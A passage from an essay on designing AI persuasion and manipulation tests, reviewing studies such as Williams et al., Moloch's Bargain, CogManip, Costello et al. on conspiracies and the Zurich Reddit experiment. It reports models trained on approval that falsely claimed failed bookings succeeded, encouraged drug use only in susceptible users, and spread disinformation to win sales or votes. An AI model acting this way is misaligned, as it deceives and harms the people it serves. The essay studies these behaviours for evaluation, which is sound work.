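The fact-checking ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84), but that comparison used 198 messages from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It did not include the newer version, which made many more false claims.

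A tester's instruction can therefore change more than one tactic. "Use lots of facts" sounds like a request for rational persuasion, but it also led the model to make more false claims.

### Training on user approval

A chatbot can also learn from whether people liked its replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that already had safety training and trained it further on approval from simulated users, which were also language models. They did not give it a list of manipulative tactics or tell it to manipulate anyone.

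In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users tended to react badly if the model mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip with questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it ignored the failure and asked for more details. The reward favoured hiding the error, but the model found these ways of doing so by itself.

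In another setting, which resembled therapy, the researchers made a small share of users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A test on a few dozen ordinary users would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

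The researchers built these temptations into the experiment, and they concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The results therefore can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, but they do show that a model can find manipulative tactics when it is rewarded for them, and can use them only on people who are susceptible to them.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later found something similar with audiences instead of individual users. It trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers.

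| Setting | Gain for the model | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative changes, so the 188.6% figure could partly reflect a low starting point. For test design, it matters more that the behaviour appeared even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. A tester who writes "do not deceive the customer" and then trains the savings chatbot on completed sales needs to check afterwards whether the chatbot still follows that instruction.

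These experiments rewarded models for different things, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on real people's changes of opinion, which pushed the models towards making more claims and being less accurate. The studies that rewarded approval used simulated people, who may be easier to fool than real people or may like different things. A test that trains the savings chatbot on sales to simulated customers might teach it tactics that would make real customers end the chat.

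### What a grader with a fixed list can miss

If the model can find its own tactics, the tester also needs a way to notice them. Williams and colleagues ran existing tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) on their manipulative models. The models often scored about the same as before training, and sometimes better. When the researchers used a language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, some models learned subtler manipulation instead, because the filter missed it and training still rewarded it.

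Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, use a much longer list. Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, in which a chatbot with a hidden goal talks to a simulated user for four turns. The researchers tell the chatbot about the user's weaknesses and let it choose its own replies. A judge then gives each conversation a score from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies:

| Group | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Information | Inventing facts; faking authority; defending an error after the user points it out; denying the user's experience; blurring concepts; blaming the user for an outside problem |
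| Emotion | Agreeing with the user's mistakes; excessive empathy or flattery; false urgency; making the user dependent; emotional blackmail |
| Strategy | Bluffing; conceding a small point to win the main one; pretending to share the user's aims; feigning neutrality |

The chatbot can use any tactic, but the judge has to fill in a form with 15 fields for strategies and no field for anything else. The total score is the sum of those 15 fields. If a tactic isn't on the form, the judge can leave it out or record it under the nearest category.

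Suppose the savings chatbot answers every question with 40 accurate statistics until the customer gives up checking and takes its word. The chatbot makes no false statements and doesn't flatter or threaten the customer. Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable, but it weakens the customer's reasoning, and none of the 15 strategies describes it. A similar approach worked best in the levers study.

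The two lists also differ. Excessive empathy and flattery were among the most common strategies in CogManip, with an average score above 3, but Google DeepMind's list of eight tactics doesn't include them. It covers invented facts only when they also serve as a false promise, a scare or another listed tactic. Google DeepMind's list includes pressure to conform, but CogManip has no field for it. The same chatbot could therefore look fairly harmless on one list and manipulative on the other.

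A tactic can also be absent from the results because the test gave the model few chances to use it. Two strategies, defending an error and denying the user's experience, never appeared in CogManip's 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues think safety training has suppressed them, which is plausible. But a chatbot can defend an error only after a user has pointed one out, and a simulated user may not do that often in four turns.

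With this form, the judge can also find manipulation that isn't there, and some of what it called feigned neutrality may have been real neutrality. The researchers told the judge that even subtle actions count and that it should not give a zero lightly. When they instructed one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for feigned neutrality rose. Across all models, users resisted more when that score was higher.

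Checking the judge against people does not solve the problem of the missing tactic. Fourteen annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations using the same 15 strategies as the judge, so they could have agreed with it perfectly and still missed the 40 statistics. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459, which Yue and colleagues take as strong support for the judge, though it looks moderate at best to me. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that automated scores may not capture novel tactics.

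CogManip appears to contradict Google DeepMind on whether manipulation works. In CogManip, higher manipulation scores correlated strongly with lower user resistance (−0.89), and emotional blackmail was the strategy most strongly linked to low resistance. In Google DeepMind's experiments with human participants, fear and guilt were associated with less success. I trust the human result more, because in CogManip GPT-4o played the user and also scored both manipulation and resistance in the same reply. Giving a high score for blackmail may well have led it to score the user's resistance lower.

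Adding an "other" field with room for a description would be an easy improvement. It also helps to compare people's behaviour with a control group's, because this can show an effect even when nobody has a name for the tactic. If customers open more accounts than the control group after talking to a chatbot that scores zero on every listed strategy, the tester has good reason to read the transcripts.

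## Whether the tested model may lie

Testers who let a model choose its own tactics often still forbid it to lie, as Google DeepMind's team did in the condition without a list of tactics. Banning lies is different from restricting the model to tactics available to humans, because people lie too. Under a ban on lying, the savings chatbot could still flatter customers or play on their fears, as long as everything it told them was true.

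The ban on lying exists mainly to protect the volunteers, but it can also change the result a great deal. How much seems to depend on whether the model is arguing for something true.

### Why researchers limit deception

Volunteers have to give informed consent, which is harder to get when researchers plan to have the chatbot lie. If the consent form for the savings test said that the chatbot would falsely promise that withdrawals were allowed at any time, nobody would believe the promise. Researchers can use a vaguer warning instead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) warned participants that information in the study might not be accurate. Participants also knew they were talking to an AI.

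Researchers sometimes mislead people about the chatbot even when they want its claims to be accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues told American participants that the AI was neutral, although it had instructions to promote either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They revealed this afterwards. Nature Asia wrote that participants in the experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which doesn't match the researchers' description of the American experiment.

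Researchers usually hold a debriefing after the experiment to explain what was untrue, but this may not be enough. A participant who closes the browser halfway through the savings test never sees the correction, and one who sees it may remember the promise longer than the correction. Either could then lock away money they need.

The developer's safeguards can also keep a test from measuring what the model can do. If the model refuses to lie, a low score shows that the safeguards worked during the test, but not what someone could do with the model after removing them.

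Some researchers avoid these problems by forbidding deception altogether. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. The researchers told it not to fabricate evidence or persuade through deception. The ban probably didn't limit the model much, because it was arguing for the consensus among academic economists and had plenty of real evidence.

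### Persuading people to believe conspiracies

Costello and colleagues tested what happens without the ban. Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again after the conversation. The typical conversation in the first three experiments lasted just over five minutes.

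These three experiments all used GPT-4o. The first used a version that had lost nearly all its safeguards through extra training, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers withdrew that permission and told the standard model to always use accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model and instructions | People | Change in belief, arguing for the theory | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
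|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the standard model would already promote conspiracies in 97% of conversations. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy by roughly two thirds but did not significantly change the effect of arguing against one.

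The instruction made the model less persuasive in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to argue for the theory, but judging from their figures, about four of the roughly seven points lost came from weaker arguments and about three from that failure.

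The comparison has some problems. The researchers recruited each group separately, so people were not randomly assigned to the honest model, and the third group was about eleven years younger on average than the second. The researchers also treat all the results of the third experiment as exploratory. But age did not reliably predict how much people's views changed, and the contrast within the third experiment doesn't depend on the other two. In that experiment, the researchers randomly assigned which side the model took, and arguing against the theory changed people's views more than twice as much as arguing for it.

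These results differ from those of the 2025 study of 707 political issues, in which telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. This is probably because most political issues have real evidence on both sides. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the conspiracy claims in the third row's experiments and the two before it as false, so an honest persuader had much less evidence to use. If so, being honest would make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive when selling a good savings account, but much less persuasive when selling a fraudulent scheme.

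### Misleading people with true statements

The honest model still raised belief by 4.6 points on average. Some of its claims were false despite the instruction, but Costello and colleagues think it also misled people with true claims, which they call paltering. The savings chatbot would be paltering if it truthfully told a customer that the account pays 4% a year but let her go on thinking she could withdraw the money at any time.

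In the first three experiments, belief in the conspiracy rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims for it were most accurate. A tester who checks each sentence for accuracy can therefore pass a conversation that leaves the person with a false belief. The instruction "say nothing false" permits paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. "Do not mislead" forbids it but is much harder to check.

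### Newer models and their own safeguards

The fourth experiment, run in 2026, used four of the most advanced models at the time. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence, but left each developer's safeguards on.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
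| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy in most conversations, whatever its instructions. Its score is a good sign for its safeguards, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how persuasive the model would be without them. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a version with the safeguards removed, as they had for GPT-4o.

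Among the other three, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and persuaded people the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in many other ways, but this result is another reason not to treat the number of lies as a measure of persuasive power.

Arguing against a conspiracy theory changed both people's beliefs and what they were willing to post in public, but promoting one mainly changed their beliefs. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The posts were hypothetical because the researchers did not want to spread real conspiracy theories. Arguing against the theory lowered the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, that share rose by only 8.8 points, which was not quite statistically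 significant, and the result for Grok 4 was similar. A test that measured only posts would have made the lying models look fairly harmless.

### Correcting the lies

Costello and colleagues corrected the lies before participants left. Everyone who had talked with a chatbot promoting a conspiracy read a notice that the chatbot might have used fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood. They then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim.

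One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after the standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

That case is extreme, but the averages moved in the same direction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, again to below the starting level.

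This is a good argument that researchers can study lies without doing much harm, at least with this kind of subject, but it has limits. The final rating came straight after the correction, so it doesn't show whether the correction lasted. In the first experiment, promoting one conspiracy also slightly raised belief in others that the chatbot had never mentioned, and the correction dealt only with claims from the conversation. Pushing belief below its starting level is also no problem when the belief is that the moon landing was a hoax, but it would be if a correction about an election left people less favourable to a candidate than before the experiment.

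A fraudster, of course, sends no correction.

### Barring facts is different from barring falsehoods

Lin and colleagues instead tested an instruction not to use facts. Shortly before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the Canadian experiment (1,530 participants) and the Polish one (2,118), some of the chatbots received this instruction and others could argue normally.

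The table shows how many points people moved towards the chatbot's candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Candidate | Facts allowed | Facts barred |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney, Canada | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 5.2 | 0.4, not significant |

Another way to measure the effect is to compare people who talked with rival chatbots. In Poland, the two groups ended 9.9 points apart when the chatbots could use facts. Barring facts reduced the gap by 7.7 points, which is the 78% drop that Science in Poland reported. Barring personalised messages instead reduced it by only 1.6 points, which was not significant. Because the 9.9-point gap comes from two chatbots pushing people in opposite directions, it is not directly comparable with an effect measured against a neutral chat.

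The American experiment had 2,306 participants and no condition that barred facts. The effect there was about a third as large as in the other two countries. Voters may have known the candidates too well for a short chat to make much difference.

The instruction used in the Canadian and Polish experiments removed true facts as well as false claims. It also forbade "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" and other persuasion by reasons, and told the chatbot to keep to generalities. One chatbot compared Carney to a ship's captain and then to a gardener. The results therefore show what a chatbot can do with metaphors and warm feelings, without evidence or argument. They don't show how much of the drop in persuasion came from losing the facts alone, so they are not evidence that an honest chatbot is less persuasive.

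If the savings chatbot may not use facts, it can compare savings to an oak tree but cannot mention the 4% rate or the two-year lock. This rule removes most of what makes persuasion rational. If the chatbot may not use falsehoods, it can mention both, along with any number of other accurate statistics. This rule removes deception but still allows rational persuasion, and may also allow paltering.

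An instruction to be accurate also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Lin and colleagues asked for fact-based arguments and, in the American experiment, let the chatbot search the web. The chatbots still made inaccurate claims, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries, according to the abstract Rand posted for his research group (*AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, 2025). A tester who reports an honesty-only result therefore needs to check the transcripts, since the model may have lied or been wrong.

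### Two tests on the same forum

Two older tests used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The tests reached different results, but lying does not necessarily explain the difference.

OpenAI ran its test offline, on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Its models wrote replies to the posts, and human evaluators rated how persuasive the models' replies and people's replies were. GPT-4o's replies scored near the 78th percentile of the human replies.

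Researchers at the University of Zurich posted on the live forum without telling anyone. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers November 2024 to March 2025. AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the researchers discarded those that had since been deleted, which left 478. Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time, compared with 18% for replies that also used guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, and 3% for human replies. Those rates put the two AI versions at the 98th and 99th percentiles of the forum's users.

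The accounts claimed false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them. The Decoder reported that the accounts often invented experiences to make their arguments more credible or moving.

These lies may have helped, because many readers treat a survivor's account of an assault as evidence and cannot check it. But the tests differed in so many other ways that the gap of about 20 percentiles shows very little about the effect of lying.

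| | OpenAI's test | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Evaluators | The person who had posted the opinion |
| Outcome | A rating of persuasiveness | A delta |
| Comparison group | Human replies | Forum users, by their individual success rates |
| Persuader | GPT-4o | Several models, with another AI picking the best of 16 drafts |
| Setting | Offline copy of the forum | Public discussion |

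How persuasive an AI appears depends on the comparison group. OpenAI compared AI replies with human replies, while the Zurich team compared the AI's average success rate with the average rates of individual users, most of whom rarely earned a delta. The Zurich team's AI beat nearly every user on that measure, even though more than four in five posters were not persuaded by it.

More than half of the posts were discarded, which could also have affected the result. If people who disliked the AI's replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rate would look better than it was. The Zurich experiment also had no group of replies without invented identities, so it can't separate the effect of the lies from that of the arguments. A third version imitated replies that had earned deltas in the past. It had the lowest success rate, 9%, which put it at the 88th percentile.

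Both tests are now history. They used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced several times over.

### The objections to the Reddit experiment

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the work. They argued that people on the forum had asked for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. The University of Zurich told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that its risks were minimal.

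This defence is weak because people who ask for arguments haven't agreed to be lied to. Somebody who posts an opinion about sexual violence may want to hear from survivors, but they haven't agreed to hear from a program pretending to be one. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch reported. Unlike the people on Reddit, participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments knew that they were in a study, could leave it, and were given a correction for each lie.

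The harm also extended beyond the people the AI persuaded. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking with people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Swissinfo reported concerns about data protection, because the researchers had apparently profiled some users. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, described the method as flawed but the ethical breach as the bigger issue.

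The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media, but its decisions were not legally binding. The principal investigator received a formal warning, Reddit made legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to talk to online communities before experimenting on them.

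The researchers seem to have had an alternative. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and it had taken part in other studies. If they had asked, the forum might have refused, or the study might have gone ahead without false identities. That version would have been a less realistic test of an influence operation, which uses false identities, but people might have been able to rely on its results.

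### The risks an honesty-only test covers

An honesty-only test suits threat models in which the persuader has good reason to tell the truth, such as a regulated bank or a political party that expects journalists to check its claims. The test can measure how much such a persuader changes people's minds with accurate but one-sided arguments. If the rule bars only false statements, the test also covers paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

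A test that forbids the model to lie is a poor test of fraud. A fraudster who wants a customer's pension will promise returns that don't exist, and an honest model can't make that promise. The test also can't cover influence operations that use invented voters or victims, because a false identity is a lie even if every argument is sound. For conspiracies and other false beliefs, the test covers part of the risk but can badly understate it. With GPT-4o, it would have measured 4.6 points instead of about 12.

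A tester can measure some of the missing risk without repeating the Reddit experiment. If the chatbot lies about an invented investment fund and a debriefing explains that the fund does not exist, nobody is left with a false belief about a real one. But people know nothing about an invented fund and can't detect the lies, so the test may overstate how well lying would work with a savings account they could look up. Lies about real subjects avoid that problem, but the tester then has to correct them as thoroughly as Costello and colleagues did.

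## Whether the tested model may write more and faster than a person

Even a chatbot that never lies can send a customer 300 words of accurate statistics before a salesperson has typed a greeting. Testers can leave the AI's throughput (how much text it produces in a given time) unrestricted or limit it to the pace of one person typing. That choice can determine whether the AI beats skilled people or only ties with them.

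### Rough parity before 2026

Studies up to early 2025 found that AI and people were, on average, about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total and models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The meta-analysis measures the difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. The combined g was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If customers' ratings of the savings account had a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would mean a difference of half a point on a 100-point scale.

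The results behind that average varied widely, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single text of fewer than 500 words. With enough time, a slow writer can produce a text that short as well as a fast one can, so these comparisons could hardly have revealed an advantage from writing more and faster.

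The other five comparisons used conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the format, the model and the subject together, AI did better compared with people in conversations than in single texts, by about half a standard deviation. But the same analysis put GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. It used five explanatory variables for only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise.

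Individual experiments with GPT-4 had already suggested that AI might be more persuasive than people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either another person or GPT-4 over several short rounds. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64.4% of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* tested 4,955 participants and found that GPT-4's written messages rivalled those of human persuasion experts and were more persuasive on some issues.

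UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 33 participants pretended to be considering a change such as going vegan or buying an electric car, then chatted with a person or with GPT-4. They found GPT-4 more persuasive. It made more arguments and wrote more, while the human persuaders were better at asking questions. The sample was too small to prove much, but the result gave researchers a good reason to check whether the amount of text mattered.

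### Who the human persuaders were

A comparison with people also depends on which people the tester recruits. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to recruit the best people available for their 2026 study. It included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation |
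|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the 56 | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of live practice, 8 hours of coaching |
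| Professional canvassers | 19 for opinions, 18 for donations | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice |

The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. To find the selected laypeople, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade a separate pool of 2,634 people. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% of the persuaders to the main experiment.

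All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also voted to choose the ten UK policy positions they expected to argue best, and everyone else, including the AI, had to argue for the same positions.

For each conversation, debaters earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so a debater who was half as persuasive earned £7.50. This is a much stronger incentive than most volunteers in persuasion studies get, so it's hard to attribute the results to a lack of effort by the debaters.

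### How far ahead the AI was

The next table shows each group's effect, in percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group. The figures come from one pooled analysis of the first three experiments.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
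| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI's effect was around 13 points, nearly three times that of random laypeople but only about one and a half times that of elite debaters. A headline such as "AI is three times as persuasive as humans" can therefore depend on which humans were recruited. The selected laypeople came within about a point of the debaters, so a tester who can't afford to hire elite debaters may get a fairly demanding baseline by holding a tournament among laypeople. It's not clear how much of the selected group's advantage over the random group came from talent, since they were also paid better and had more practice.

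The AI led on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the best of them, a coached debater, was 4 points behind the AI. Of the participants who first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of human persuaders.

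### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides, by coaching the debaters and by slowing the AI.

Forty-three returning debaters received a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. The tool also showed what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After eight hours with it, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

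Slowing the AI was harder than it sounds. The researchers could delay each reply, and they drew the delays at random around an average of 92 seconds. But the models followed instructions about length only loosely, with some writing too much and others too little. So the researchers gave each model a new target every day, using this formula:

New target = (51 − p × average length so far) ÷ (1 − p)

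The researchers wanted an average of 51 words, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose a model has averaged 57 words when half the conversations are done. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words, which brings the average back to 51 if the model complies. But the slowed AI actually averaged 55 words, close to the debaters' average.

The table compares each persuader with the normal AI in the same experiment, which gives the AI a 6.0-point lead over the uncoached debaters. The pooled analysis gives a smaller lead because it also uses the AI's results from the other experiments.

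| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind the normal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters, first experiment | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters, second experiment | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI, second experiment | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Normal AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), though either side could still have a small advantage. The normal AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5).

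A pace limit would therefore have changed this test's conclusion from "AI beats world-class debaters" to "AI is about as good as they are". The slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, which was roughly 70% of its normal effect and more than any group of people managed without coaching.

### What the throughput test can and can't separate

The researchers randomly assigned each participant in the second experiment to the normal AI, the slowed AI, a coached debater or a neutral chatbot, so we can be fairly confident that the limits on the AI caused the drop of 4.2 points. It is less clear which limit caused it, because the researchers shortened and delayed the replies at the same time.

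Limiting length and limiting speed are different restrictions. If length matters more, a bank could get most of the effect with long emails that arrive an hour later, but if speed matters more, those emails would be a poor substitute for live chat. To find out which matters more, a tester would need four versions of the savings chatbot: long and fast, long and slow, short and fast, and short and slow. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the long and fast version and the short and slow one.

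The delay itself could also have put people off. Participants enjoyed talking with the slowed AI less than with the normal one, and a minute and a half is a long time to wait for a reply. But they also rated the slowed AI as more human, which may have helped it.

The main text refers readers to the paper's supplement for the limits of the comparison, but the conversation lengths show one of them. The researchers matched the AI to people reply by reply, yet conversations with the slowed AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with coached debaters 4.7. Multiplying turns by words per reply gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI, 280 for the debaters and 1,900 for the normal AI. The slowed AI therefore still wrote about a quarter more than the debaters it tied with.

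The chat window also slowed the people down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in text from another AI, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A working salesperson who answers the same question about withdrawals 20 times a day probably has the answer saved and can send 300 words in two seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people with prepared answers might be faster than theirs were. "Human pace" in this experiment means the pace of someone who writes every message from scratch, which is slower than many real persuaders work.

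A limit on each reply also does nothing to limit how many customers the savings chatbot can talk to at once.

### Does the AI win by making more claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI fit in more facts, or at least more checkable claims. The normal AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds over 14 minutes, while the slowed AI made about 12.

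Conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive. The researchers plotted the average persuasive effect in each of 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, against the average number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. A straight line through the points accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good for the human conditions alone (0.89) and the AI conditions alone (0.90). The number of claims was also more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

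As in the 2025 study, this evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. An R² from 13 averages is also higher than one from individual conversations would be, because averaging removes most of the differences between people.

Participants' ratings of their partners give some experimental support, because the researchers chose at random who met the slowed AI. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about 6 or 7 points. The two ratings that concern information therefore fell most, as the researchers had predicted.

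The coached debaters' results are harder to explain. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but did no better. If the number of claims explained everything, the slowed AI should have beaten them by several points, because on a logarithmic scale the step from 5 claims to 12 is nearly as large as the step from 12 to 37.

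The researchers' own analysis of individual conversations points the same way. With the slowed AI included, people were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, although the interval just includes zero (−0.1 to 3.0). Without the slowed AI, the analysis showed no sign of such a difference. The number of claims may well explain much of the normal AI's lead, but good debaters seem to persuade more with each claim, or in some way that a count of claims doesn't measure.

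Researchers also don't know why more claims would help. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each one might add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about, or that people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Whether the result counts as rational persuasion depends partly on which explanation is right. A customer has reasoned well if she is persuaded by the one fact about the savings account that applies to her, but not if she assumes the account must be good because the list of facts is long.

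In *Language models are persuasive*, which discusses the 2025 study of political issues, Stafford takes the optimistic view that language models have no magic words and persuade as anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. The 2026 results support his claim about magic words, since an AI at human pace did no better than a good human debater.

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² of 0.75) than the total number of claims. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. They may well have weighed the evidence as reasonably as they could, but much of the time they had no way to check it.

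### An unlimited pace with a prescribed strategy

The AI in these experiments could write at any length, but it could not choose its approach. The researchers told every model in the first three experiments, including the slowed one, to persuade by providing information, because that strategy had done best in their 2025 study. The human persuaders could choose their own approach. In 71% of their conversations, they said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

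This affects both results. The normal AI got its lead with only one strategy, and a model that could switch from statistics to a story when the statistics weren't working might have done better.

The tie needs even more caution. A word limit probably hurts providing information more than most strategies, because providing information depends on volume, while a good question takes only ten words. Suppose the savings chatbot may write only 55 words every 92 seconds. Asking what the customer is saving for might work better than adding two more figures about interest rates, but a chatbot told to provide information will tend to send the figures. The slowed AI's result therefore shows how well AI does at human pace with a strategy chosen for a much faster pace, which is not an upper limit on what AI could do at human pace.

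To find that limit, a tester would have to slow the model down and then search again for the best strategy, because the strategy that works best at full speed may not work best at a slower one. If the best strategy for short replies worked much better than providing information, the AI could beat the coached debaters without writing more or faster than they do.

### Canvassers and real donations

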